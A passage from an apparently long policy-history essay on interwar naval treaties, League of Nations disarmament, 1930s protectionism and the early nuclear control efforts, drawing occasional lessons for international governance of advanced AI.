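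His more serious charge is that the treaties helped cause the war. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that a future agreement might scrap, and Britain and the United States rearmed slowly after Japan gave notice. In September 1941, Japanese officials warned in a government document that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Japan therefore had a reason to strike soon, which is a form of crisis instability.

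Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, blamed the lack of new ships on Congress, the president and public opinion rather than the treaty. The building record partly supports him. A later U.S. Senate document reports that the United States "practically abandoned all naval construction" after 1922 while others built what the treaty allowed. The United States was still below its carrier limit in 1930, and according to Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, it did not reach its limits for destroyers and submarines until fiscal year 1938. The treaties allowed these ships, so they cannot have directly prevented their construction. They may have made voters and politicians complacent, but both groups were already tired of naval spending before Hughes made his offer.

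The treaties therefore seem to have restrained battleships effectively but naval competition as a whole only weakly. They depended on governments preferring limits to an arms race, and had no means to hold Japan to the limits once its leaders no longer wanted them.

### Leicht's lesson for AI

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht draws a lesson from 1922 for people who want a treaty on advanced AI. He points out that the naval race continued for years after the First World War, despite good arguments against it. It ended only when political incentives shifted, because Britain could no longer afford to compete and the Americans had little need for more ships. He likewise expects that governments will not agree in advance on broad rules for AI, but may make narrow deals once a race starts to hurt the countries leading it.

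He is right about the timing, since budgets were much worse in 1921 than in 1919 and the arguments against an arms race were no better. But his account makes the shift in incentives sound more automatic than it was. President Harding thought his country had too few ships and had called for "a big navy" after his election. Borah and the disarmament movement did not persuade him directly, but they persuaded enough voters and members of Congress to make it politically risky for him to keep building.

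The case also fits both sides of Leicht's distinction between preventing harm and reacting to it. The powers reacted to the cost of the race, but they acted before it had led to war and before most of the new ships were finished. An AI agreement could come about in a similar way if racing became expensive or unpopular before it caused a disaster. If the main harm from an AI race is a catastrophe that comes without warning, governments may feel no comparable pressure before it happens.

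The conference more strongly supports his practical advice, which is to keep workable proposals "in the drawer" until leaders suddenly want them. Hughes had a detailed plan ready that named the ships, and the final treaty stayed close to it. The failure at Geneva six years later shows how much this preparation mattered. The same three powers met with the cost of competition still in mind, but they had no formula that suited both the British and American fleets.

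## The League of Nations and the failure of general disarmament

The naval treaties covered five countries and a few kinds of ship, but the founders of the League of Nations, which began work in January 1920, wanted a general reduction of land, sea and air forces. They also wanted a promise of protection that would let countries feel safe enough to disarm.

### What the members promised

The State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations* reproduces the League's founding treaty with historical notes. In Article 8, members accepted that peace required cutting armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The Council, the League's executive body, would draft plans for the cuts, but these became binding only when governments adopted them. A government then needed the Council's agreement to exceed its limits. Members also promised to exchange "full and frank information"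 about their forces and arms industries.

Under Article 16, if a member went to war without first taking its dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, the others would treat this as an act of war against them all and immediately cut off trade and finance with it. The Council could only recommend what troops, ships and aircraft each member should contribute. This idea of joint protection became known as collective security.

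Disarmament depended on League members protecting one another. The League had no forces of its own, so members that disarmed too far would be unable to provide that protection.

### The absence of the United States

President Woodrow Wilson did more than anyone to create the League, but the US Senate rejected the treaty that contained its Covenant. Facing History's *The League of Nations* attributes this to Americans' determination never to join another foreign war. Many senators objected to Article 10, which committed members to preserve each other's territory against aggression. Wilson told his supporters to reject a version with reservations about such duties, and in March 1920 the treaty fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

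Wilson and Lloyd George had promised to help France if Germany attacked. The US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it, which left France less secure.

The United States' absence from the League also made sanctions riskier for Britain, whose navy would have to enforce any blockade and might have to stop American merchant ships. The Geneva Protocol, proposed in 1924, would have made arbitration compulsory and given victims of aggression immediate help. It failed partly because British Conservatives feared it would lead to conflict with the United States.

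The United States was not the only great power missing, as the State Department's membership list makes clear:

| Great power | Membership of the League | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | From January 1920 | None before the Second World War |
| Italy | January 1920 to December 1939 | December 1937 |
| Japan | January 1920 to March 1935 | March 1933 |
| Germany | September 1926 to October 1935 | October 1933 |
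| Soviet Union | September 1934 to December 1939 | None; the League expelled it |
| United States | Never joined | – |

### Security or equality first

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about 60 countries taking part. The United States and the Soviet Union attended, although neither was then a member of the League.

France had the strongest army on the continent and feared German rearmament. EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference* describes circular demands. France would not disarm until Britain and the United States committed to defending Europe, while Britain wanted French disarmament and an American commitment.

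Three days into the conference, the French government proposed giving the League its own armed force. France offered a brigade, warships and aircraft for a permanent international police force (League of Nations, *Proposals of the French Delegation*, 1932). It also called for compulsory arbitration, an agreed definition of an aggressor and international checks on arms agreements. None of this would take effect until every party had ratified the final treaty. The Spectator (1932) objected that an "armed super-state" was contrary to the whole intention of the Covenant, and doubted that France would give up so much independence.

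Germany demanded equality in armaments. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and forbidden it an air force. The victorious Allies had written in 1919 that German disarmament would "facilitate and hasten" a general reduction of arms, and that they would open negotiations to achieve one. They were still heavily armed thirteen years later, so Germany had a strong complaint even before Adolf Hitler came to power.

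On June 22, President Herbert Hoover tried to break the deadlock with a plan to cut the world's arms by nearly a third. Gibson (1932) told the conference in *Declaration by Mr. Gibson* that Hoover wanted to abolish tanks, bombers, chemical warfare and large mobile guns. The plan would also cut battleships and submarines by a third and other main warships by a quarter.

For armies, Hoover separated the troops needed to keep order at home from those needed for defence. He set the size of the first group using Germany's ratio of 100,000 soldiers to about 65 million people. He proposed to cut only the second group, by a third. A country with 39 million people and 300,000 soldiers could count 60,000 of them as police. It would give up 80,000 of the other 240,000 and keep 220,000 in total, more than twice Germany's allowance despite its smaller population.

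Hoover's plan proposed large cuts but settled neither of the main disputes. It would have preserved countries' relative strength, which Germany objected to, and it offered France no promise of help. The White House (1932) also said that the United States would act only if all other governments accepted, and that its army was already too small to need further cuts. According to TIME's *Hoover not Outhoovered*, Italy, Germany and Russia backed the plan, but Britain and France outmanoeuvred the Americans.

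### Which weapons were offensive

Hoover's plan relied on the idea, popular at the conference, of banning weapons that help an attacker and keeping those that help a defender. If this worked, each country could make itself safer without threatening its neighbours, which would remove the security dilemma.

In April, the conference asked its technical commissions which weapons were most offensive, most effective against national defence and most threatening to civilians. Their answers appear in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932). One large group of delegations wanted to count all tanks among these weapons. A second group wanted to include only those above roughly 20 to 25 tons, because lighter ones were useful for scouting and policing. France argued that only tanks of at least 70 tons could attack modern fortifications, and that defenders could also use heavy tanks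 as mobile fortresses.

The French were right that tanks can serve either side, since a defender needs them to drive out an army that has already broken through. But delegations also tended to judge their own weapons harmless. The United States, which had aircraft carriers, voted against a statement that carriers made aircraft more offensive. Germany, which had no air force, wanted to class all military aviation as offensive and lost by 22 votes to 7. Four of the seven supporters were countries whose forces the peace treaties had limited.

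The conference resolved on July 23 to limit the weight of tanks but did not set a figure. In the same resolution, it banned air attacks on civilians and promised to abolish all bombing once governments agreed on how to enforce the ban.

### Aviation as the new technology

Aircraft had little military importance before the First World War, but by 1932 many people thought air attack could destroy cities. In a speech that year, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* (2009) recounts that he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and placing civil aviation under international control, and that he did not want a larger bomber force to deter attack.

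In *Technological Internationalism*, the historian Waqar Zaidi (2021) describes the most ambitious of these plans. Countries would hand their bombers and large airliners to the League and keep only light aircraft. The League would run its own air force and airline and use them to enforce international law. In the chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), Zaidi argues that such plans reflected British enthusiasm for aviation and pride in British air power as well as fear of bombing. Their supporters wanted to use the new technology to create a different world order.

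The French government's plan was one version. It sorted aircraft by their weight when empty:

| Type of aircraft | Who could keep it under the French plan |
|---|---|
| Lightest military aircraft | National air forces, without conditions |
| Medium military aircraft | National air forces that promised to lend them to the League and accepted inspection |
| Heaviest military aircraft | The League |
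| Light civil aircraft | Private owners and national companies, if unsuitable for military use |
| Heavy civil aircraft | An international air service whose aircraft the League could requisition |

A country under bombardment could immediately use all its aircraft, including those it had promised to the League. France left the weight limits blank for experts to fill in later.

The plan included airliners because a country could turn them into bombers. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) held that placing weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. If countries scrapped their air forces but kept their airlines, the country with the largest airline might break out of the agreement and become the strongest air power overnight.

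Inspectors would struggle to prevent such a breakout. They could count every airliner in a country and still not know whether its government meant to carry passengers or bombs. Bombers were also hard to define. The conference's Air Commission found that several important countries used the same aircraft for bombing and scouting.

Weight limits solved only part of the problem. The heaviest civil aircraft of 1932 could lift about 27 tonnes of fuel, crew and cargo, compared with 15 tonnes for the heaviest military aircraft. The Air Commission estimated that an aircraft had to lift five or six tonnes to do serious damage to a fortress. But with gas or incendiary bombs, any aircraft with enough range that could carry more than its pilot might be effective against a city. A limit could therefore protect fortresses much better than civilians. Delegations also disagreed on how to measure capacity.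 Eighteen wanted to use empty weight alone, while 21 wanted to add engine power and wing area because an aircraft with a better engine could lift more at the same weight.

Some delegations thought the danger from converted airliners was exaggerated. Bulgaria pointed out that a country without an air force would have no crews trained to fly them on bombing missions. But conversion was a real possibility. Germany's Junkers 52, a well-known airliner, also served as a bomber in the Spanish Civil War a few years later.

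International ownership seemed to avoid the need to guess a government's intentions, because seizing the League's aircraft would itself reveal a breach, but it would not necessarily prevent one. The French memorandum left airfields in national hands and allowed ground staff to be citizens of the country where they worked. Governments would promise not to requisition the aircraft, but nothing physical would stop them from taking those on their own soil.

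Madariaga, the Spanish delegate reporting on air forces, warned that a ban on bombing civilians would remain "purely theoretical" without wider limits on bombing. His *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) proposed another committee to settle the rules for civil aircraft and the number and type of military aircraft.

Governments were unwilling to make the sacrifices that general disarmament required. Britain offered to ban bombing "save within limits" but also relied on aircraft to "police and control undeveloped regions" of its empire, as its statement in Hansard (1932) shows. According to the newspaper report *Regulation of Aviation*, the American delegate argued in February 1933 that his country's geography made international control of its civil aviation neither feasible nor desirable. Representatives of the British dominions, such as Canada and Australia,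 had also opposed giving the League its own armed force.

The Air Commission last met on March 17, 1933, a minister later told Parliament (Hansard, 1936). Anthony Eden, a British minister, had warned in 1933 that unregulated aviation would bring "stark tragedy", but by June 1935 he saw no useful purpose in reopening the talks without a wider understanding first (Hansard, 1935).

### Germany leaves

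In December 1932, Britain, France and Italy offered Germany "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". The wording satisfied both sides because it left open how to reconcile equality with security. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, before they had resolved this.

In March 1933, Britain presented a complete draft treaty, published by the League of Nations as the *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). Its opening articles treated any war that broke the Pact of Paris, a 1928 agreement to renounce war, as a breach of obligations to every party. These articles fell well short of the standing forces that France had requested.

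On October 14, 1933, Germany left the conference. Its foreign minister blamed the heavily armed states for refusing to disarm. The conference's president rejected this explanation, because the programme under discussion would have given Germany equality. Five days later, Germany gave notice that it would leave the League as well. The conference continued into 1934 without producing a treaty.

### Manchuria and Ethiopia

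On September 18, 1931, while delegates were discussing how to protect countries from attack, Japanese forces began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Japan and China both belonged to the League, so the invasion tested the protection its members already had.

The League sent a commission of inquiry and took 17 months in all to reach a judgment. On February 24, 1933, the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan. Japan cast the only opposing vote, which did not count because Japan was a party to the dispute. Members agreed not to recognise the state that Japan had created in Manchuria, but did not impose sanctions. A month later, Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, and it kept the territory.

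The League acted much faster when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Within days, the Council's members found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and most League members then imposed sanctions. They stopped buying Italian goods, cut off loans and arms, and restricted some raw materials, but not oil, which Italy's trucks, aircraft and ships depended on. Britain and France feared that an oil embargo might provoke Italy into war with them. The United States was also not bound by League sanctions, so American companies could have replaced much of the lost supply.

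Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions on July 15. Sanctions that excluded oil had failed to stop a determined government, but it remains unclear what an oil embargo would have done. Its main effect might have depended on the United States. Britain could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian troopships without relying on the United States, but it left the canal open.

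### Technical cooperation

The League did better when each country could benefit from cooperation without becoming weaker than its rivals or having to trust them to show restraint. Its health organisation shared reports of epidemics and helped establish common standards for medicines such as insulin. The League also organised loans to stabilise the economies of Austria and Hungary.

Governments could share some information even on military matters. The League published a yearly volume of statistics on national armaments, and the 1932 edition had 474 pages. The data made forces easier to compare but didn't give members a way to limit them.

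### Why disarmament failed

The requirement for unanimous votes made it hard for the League to adopt ambitious rules, but it still condemned the aggressor in both major crises. It had no way to make members act on that judgment when doing so would hurt their own interests. France had proposed a stronger League with its own forces, which other governments did not want. Better institutions might have helped, but the League's weakness partly reflected what its members were willing to accept.

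The absence of the United States from the League is the best evidence for the view that isolationism caused the arms race of the 1930s. An American guarantee might have persuaded France to disarm further, and American cooperation would have made an oil embargo more effective. But the United States attended the disarmament conference and proposed some of its largest cuts. Joining the League would not necessarily have made American voters willing to fight for it. Britain, a member throughout, avoided measures that might have led to war with Italy.

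The Depression is a less convincing direct cause. In 1921, an economic slump helped persuade naval powers to stop building battleships. Hoover made the same financial case in 1932, estimating that disarmament could save $10 billion to $15 billion over ten years. This time budget pressure did not produce an agreement, probably because France wanted to keep an advantage that it thought protected it and Germany wanted to remove that advantage. The Depression mattered more indirectly, by helping Hitler win support.

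The best explanation for the later failures is that some governments were determined to expand. No likely disarmament treaty would have satisfied Hitler for long, and Japan and Italy both attacked other members of the League while they still belonged to it. Japan gave notice that it would leave about 18 months after invading Manchuria, and Italy did so more than two years after invading Ethiopia. In these cases, leaving the League was a consequence of aggression rather than its cause. This fits the rival explanation that hostility between states produces both weak common rules and an arms race.

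"Isolationism" is also a misleading label for much of the period. Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, treats the term as problematic and ties it to the internationalist rhetoric of the 1930s and 1940s. League membership alone is a poor measure of a country's willingness to cooperate, since the United States refused to join but negotiated naval limits, while Japan was a member when it invaded Manchuria.

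The Disarmament Conference had been deadlocked for almost a year before Hitler took office, so his rise to power cannot explain its early failure. If a firm American commitment to France could have rescued the talks, it would most likely have done so in 1932, when the German government was still seeking equality through negotiation.

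## Tariffs, trade blocs and self-sufficiency in the 1930s

*Globalization and Nationalism* recounts that the officials who rebuilt the world economy after 1945 were convinced that nationalistic policies had helped bring on both the Depression and the war. They opened the GATT trade agreement with a ban on discriminatory trade policies, though they allowed exceptions. Their reading of the 1930s is still the main historical reason to fear that countries will be quicker to fight when they trade less.

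The argument begins in 1930, when the United States raised its tariffs, other countries retaliated and world trade collapsed. Britain and France turned to their empires for trade. Germany had no colonies, and Italy and Japan had smaller empires, so all three struggled to sell enough abroad to pay for imported food, oil and metals. They armed to seize the supplies they could no longer buy, and with less trade they had less to lose from war.

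In 1935, Folke Hilgerdt, a League of Nations economist, warned that trade deals between pairs of countries would make raw materials harder for some countries to obtain and could lead to "an intensified fight for influence" over undeveloped regions (quoted in De Bromhead, Fernihough and colleagues, *When Britain Turned Inward*, 2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1930 | The United States raises tariffs on a wide range of imports, and several countries retaliate |
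| July 1931 | Germany restricts purchases of foreign currency |
| September 1931 | Japanese forces begin seizing Manchuria; three days later Britain leaves the gold standard |
| November 1931 to August 1932 | Britain abandons free trade and agrees to favour imports from its empire |
| September 1934 | Germany brings its imports under state control |
| October 1935 | Italy invades Ethiopia, and League sanctions follow |
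| 1936 | Italy and then Germany adopt large programmes for self-sufficiency |
| July 1937 | Japan begins a full-scale war in China |

### How much trade the tariffs destroyed

The Smoot-Hawley tariff began as a promise to farmers in the 1928 U.S. presidential campaign. Members of Congress then traded votes to protect industries in their own states, and the bill grew to cover a wide range of manufactured goods. President Hoover signed it on June 17, 1930. The act raised the average tariff on goods subject to duty by about six percentage points.

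In *The Price of Protection*, Mitchener and Pedemonte (2026) compared monthly American imports of 73 products, some of which faced higher tariffs after June 1930. Each extra percentage point of tariff cut imports of a product by about 4 per cent compared with the unaffected products. Total American imports fell by 37 per cent in the first year. In their model, the tariff caused about a quarter of that fall, and the Depression caused most of the rest.

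Two other estimates are close to this one. De Bromhead and colleagues cite Douglas Irwin's finding that American imports would have fallen by 31.9 per cent between spring 1930 and summer 1932 even with unchanged tariff rates, compared with the actual 41.2 per cent. They attribute about a quarter of the fall in British imports between 1929 and 1933 to protection.

Falling prices during the Depression also made existing tariffs heavier. Many were fixed sums per pound or per yard, so if the price of a good fell from a dollar to 50 cents, a 10-cent duty rose from 10 to 20 per cent of the price. The average American rate on dutiable goods rose from 44 per cent in 1930 to 59 per cent in 1932, more because prices fell than because Congress raised duties.

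The effect of trade barriers on world trade as a whole is less certain. Jacks and Novy (2019), in *Trade blocs and trade wars during the interwar period*, calculate that world exports fell by 49 per cent in real terms between 1929 and 1932, while world output fell by only 10 per cent. They think rising trade barriers played a strong part and that changes in the kinds of goods countries traded also contributed, but they say the exact causes remain elusive. Trade can fall sharply in a slump even without new tariffs, because people put off buying traded goods such as cars before they stop paying for housing, which is not traded.

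### Who retaliated

Thirty-five countries and colonies had protested against the American bill by the autumn of 1929. Canada later put extra duties on 16 American products that made up nearly a third of what the United States sold there. Spain raised its duties on cars, tyres and film equipment, most of which it bought from American companies.

Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2022), in *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, measured the damage using quarterly trade figures for 99 countries and colonies. After allowing for how much each country cut its imports overall and how much American exports fell everywhere, they found that countries that retaliated cut their purchases from the United States by an extra 28 to 32 per cent. In a 2021 draft, Mitchener and colleagues also found an extra cut of 15 to 22 per cent by countries that had protested without officially retaliating. The retaliators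 hit American cars especially hard, since cars were easy to recognise and local industries could do without them.

Jacks and Novy describe retaliation as rare and think most governments raised barriers against all countries to protect themselves from falling prices. The two accounts are compatible, because the few countries that did retaliate made up 38 per cent of American trade in 1928.

However, the countries in the trade war were mostly not the ones that later fought each other. The main retaliators were Canada, Australia, France, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Cuba, Mexico, Argentina, Uruguay and Paraguay. Italy was the only one of the three later aggressors in this group, though Germany and Japan protested. Canada retaliated forcefully but later fought on the same side as the United States.

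### Staying on gold and closing markets

Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed rate. A government that kept this promise in a slump could not freely cut interest rates or create money, because it might run out of gold. When Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, the pound fell and British goods became cheaper abroad, which put more pressure on countries still on it.

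In *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (2010), Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found that countries that stayed on the gold standard generally restricted trade more than those that let their currencies fall. Tariffs, quotas and currency controls were among the few tools that countries on gold had left for protecting jobs and gold reserves. Britain fits the pattern poorly, because it introduced tariffs after leaving gold.

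This finding complicates the idea that common rules keep markets open. The gold standard was a shared rule, although no treaty enforced it, and the governments that kept to it longest tended to close their markets the most. If they had agreed to devalue together, they might have had less need for tariffs. Without such an agreement, leaving gold unilaterally was probably better for trade than staying on it.

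### Whether the blocs redirected trade

Britain had mostly practised free trade since the nineteenth century. In November 1931, a new government dominated by protectionist Conservatives put duties of 50 per cent on many manufactured goods from outside the empire. It added a general tariff of 10 per cent in February 1932. At a conference in Ottawa that summer, Britain and self-governing parts of its empire such as Canada and Australia agreed to favour each other's goods, a policy known as imperial preference.

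Germany made deals with countries in south-eastern Europe and Latin America. It often paid for their goods with credits that they could spend only in Germany, which saved its scarce gold and foreign currency. Japan traded more with Korea and Taiwan, which it already ruled, and with the parts of China it had occupied. League of Nations figures reproduced by de Bromhead and colleagues show how far each country's trade shifted:

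| Country and its bloc | Share of imports, 1929 | Share of imports, 1938 | Share of exports, 1929 | Share of exports, 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: its empire and the Commonwealth | 30% | 42% | 44% | 50% |
| Germany: south-eastern Europe and Latin America | 17% | 28% | 13% | 25% |
| Japan: Korea, Taiwan, Manchuria and the rest of China | 26% | 45% | 35% | 63% |
| Italy: its colonies and Ethiopia | 2% | 2% | 2% | 23% |

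Some of this shift might have happened without new policies. Eichengreen and Irwin (1995) found that Commonwealth countries already traded unusually heavily with each other in 1928. *Politics, Institutions, and Trade* (Gowa and Hicks 2013) used about 35,000 observations on the trade of 54 countries between 1919 and 1938 and found that no bloc raised trade among its members as a whole or reduced trade with outsiders.

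De Bromhead and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Britain by looking at individual products. They used data on British imports of 258 goods from 42 countries, and the tariffs and quotas on each, to estimate what Britain would have imported if it had kept its 1930 policies. The empire's share of imports in their sample rose from 27 per cent in 1930 to 39.2 per cent in 1935. Under the old policies it would have reached only 31.4 per cent, so the new policies explain nearly two-thirds of the rise.

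Studies that use a country's average tariff can miss this effect. A tariff on Argentine wheat that exempts Canadian wheat may barely change the average, but it gives British millers a strong reason to buy from Canada. De Bromhead and colleagues tested this by repeating part of their analysis with a single average tariff on each country's goods. Tariffs then seemed to explain only 13 per cent of the shift towards the empire between 1930 and 1933, compared with 51 per cent when they used the detailed data.

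The British result also fits one of Gowa and Hicks's findings, that imperial preference increased trade between Britain and its dominions, though not among the dominions. Policy therefore seems likely to have redirected a good deal of British trade. Nobody has shown the same for the German and Japanese blocs in comparable detail.

### From lost trade to war

Governments can redirect trade without making war more likely, so any link between the two needs separate evidence. British protection cannot have caused Japan's invasion of Manchuria, which is a problem for the usual account of Japan. The invasion began two months before Britain introduced its emergency duties and almost a year before the Ottawa agreements.

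The American tariff came early enough to have affected Japanese politics, but it left raw silk, Japan's largest export to the United States, free of duty. The Depression was the main cause of Japanese silk farmers' severe hardship, as Americans bought less silk and prices collapsed. That hardship may well have helped the Japanese army win support.

The case that trade barriers mattered is stronger for Japan's later expansion. In 1934 Britain imposed quotas on Japanese textiles in many of its colonies, which gave Japanese nationalists evidence that their country could not rely on markets controlled by others. But the quotas came after Japan had taken Manchuria and given notice that it would leave the League of Nations.

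Germany's own policies partly caused its shortage of foreign currency. It kept the official value of the Reichsmark high when other countries devalued, which made its exports expensive. Rearmament then required more imported metals and fuel while drawing factories away from export production. By 1934 the government was running short of foreign currency to pay for imports. The shortage would have been much smaller if Germany had armed less and devalued.

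Most protectionist powers, including the United States, Britain and France, were slow to rearm, unlike Germany and Japan. World trade was also recovering during the years when Germany and Japan were arming faster. According to Jacks and Novy, real world exports rose by 82 per cent between 1932 and 1937, to about 93 per cent of their 1929 level. The recovery was uneven, however, and 63 per cent of the country pairs in their data still traded less with each other in 1938 than in 1929.

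The best remaining argument is political. The Depression helped Hitler win votes, and Hitler started the war in Europe. But this argument makes tariffs important only if they did a lot to cause the Depression. Mitchener and Pedemonte estimate that the 1930 tariff cost the United States about 0.2 per cent of GDP. The loss was small partly because imports were only about 4 per cent of the economy. A tariff war could hurt a country such as Germany more, but it was at most one of several things that deepened the slump there.

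### Mulder's argument about sanctions

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the threat of blockade and sanctions, which the League of Nations' founders intended to keep the peace, pushed Germany, Italy and Japan towards autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. Because these countries lacked important raw materials, the search for self-sufficiency also gave them a reason to conquer territory.

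The argument starts with the Allied blockade in the First World War, which contributed to several hundred thousand civilian deaths in Central Europe. The Allies continued it after the armistice to make Germany accept their peace terms. The League of Nations Covenant then made blockade a standing threat in peacetime. Mulder finds that the threat worked against small states, and helped stop Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 from pressing attacks on their neighbours.

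Larger powers could instead try to protect themselves by storing supplies, replacing imports with synthetic materials or taking control of places that produced what they needed. The sanctions on Italy in 1935 gave them another reason to do so, because about 50 countries showed that they could cut most of their trade with a great power at short notice. Mussolini announced a campaign for autarky in March 1936, while the sanctions were still in force. Later that year Hitler began a Four-Year Plan to produce synthetic fuel, rubber and other materials at home.

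If Mulder is right, sanctions created a security dilemma. League members saw them as protection against aggressors, while Germany, Italy and Japan saw them as a threat to their survival. Each step those countries took to resist a blockade also made it easier for them to wage war, which alarmed their neighbours. The American oil embargo of 1941 fits this pattern well. The United States cut off Japan's oil after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and a few months later Japan attacked the United States and the territories in South-East Asia that could supply it with oil.

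Timing is a serious objection to giving League sanctions much of the blame. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Germany signed a contract for synthetic petrol in December 1933 and took control of imports in 1934, all before the League had imposed sanctions on anyone. Mulder can answer that these governments remembered the wartime blockade and knew what the Covenant threatened. But they would have remembered the blockade even if the League had never existed. The sanctions on Italy may have sped up Germany's Four-Year Plan, but shortages of foreign currency and fuel in 1936 also gave Germany reason to start one.

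Fear of a blockade also cannot explain why only some countries chose conquest. Switzerland and Sweden depended heavily on imports and suffered shortages in the First World War, but they did not invade their neighbours. Plans for conquest could themselves cause the fear, because a government has most reason to fear sanctions when it is planning something that would provoke them.

Other critics would say that the sanctions failed because they were too weak. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia within a week. This is a second-hand account of a boast between allies, so it deserves little weight by itself. But it fits a modest version of Mulder's argument, that the worst choice is a measure that frightens a country into self-sufficiency without stopping what it is doing. People now have a similar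 disagreement about whether chip controls hold China back or speed up its efforts to make its own chips.

### Self-sufficiency as preparation for war

The opposite explanation is that governments already planning a war sought self-sufficiency so that they could fight it. The evidence for this is strong in Germany's case. On February 3, 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Hitler told senior officers that he wanted to rebuild the armed forces and spoke of conquering living space in the east. In his 1936 memorandum for the Four-Year Plan, he demanded that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years. He treated domestic production as a temporary measure and expected expansion to solve the shortage of food and raw materials permanently.

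Some Japanese officers reasoned similarly. Ishiwara Kanji, who helped plan the seizure of Manchuria, expected a war with the United States and wanted the region's resources for it. He and others had studied Germany's defeat in the First World War and concluded that Japan could not win a long war while it depended on imports. This supports Mulder's point about the blockade's influence, but these officers also wanted self-sufficiency because they expected to fight.

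Italy's conquest of Ethiopia created a trade bloc that bought Italian goods but supplied almost none of the materials Italy lacked. The share of Italian exports going to Ethiopia and Italy's colonies rose from 4 per cent in 1932 to 23 per cent in 1938, while the share of imports coming from them stayed below 2 per cent.

Britain shows that a country can prepare for a possible war without planning to start one. When the politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for imperial preference in 1903, supporters already hoped that a more self-sufficient empire would be better able to survive a war. Jacks and Novy find that trade within the Commonwealth was intensifying from about 1920 and link this to the shortages of the First World War, though their estimates are imprecise and could also be consistent with no change. Gowa and Hicks argue that Britain and Germany used their trade blocs to tie smaller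 countries to themselves in case of another great war.

The sequence therefore differs by country, but other countries' protectionism does not look like the main cause of rearmament in any of the three aggressors. Lower tariffs after 1933 would probably have changed little in Germany, where the government wanted to expand its territory and used its control of trade to prepare for that. A milder slump before 1933 might have mattered much more, because it could have kept Hitler out of office.

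## Agreements on new weapons since 1945

After the invention of the atomic bomb, governments reconsidered handing a dangerous technology to an international body, an idea they had rejected for aircraft in the 1930s. When that failed again, they tried capping missiles, banning biological weapons and inspecting nuclear power plants. Some of these agreements reduced competition, while others shifted it to areas they didn't cover or formalized what members had already decided to do.

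### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, four months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the period as rare because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up.

A group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the first detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in March 1946. The report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a UN authority that would own all the uranium and other raw materials for bombs and run every mine, refinery and plant with military uses. The authority would spread these plants across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would transfer its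 bombs and factories in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch made it tougher and left mining and refining to private companies. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a different plan:

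| Issue | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a staged process | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | A UN authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Punishment | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country sets penalties in its own law |
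| Security Council veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |

Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto, although it probably had little strategic value. The only real penalty for a great power was war, and other countries could threaten war whatever the Council decided.

The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet order was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

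In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last, which made a deal less likely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium it needed. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

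The lack of a common rule did not start the nuclear arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union both continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks on the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet one had sped up after Hiroshima. A workable rule might still have stopped the race. According to the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the early 1970s, the attempt failed and "the nuclear arms race ensued". The number of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The case fits the explanation that hostility causes both racing and weak rules, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

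### From a test ban to missile limits

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more interested in smaller agreements. In 1963 they set up a hotline between their leaders and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from abroad. The ban left out underground tests because these were harder to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

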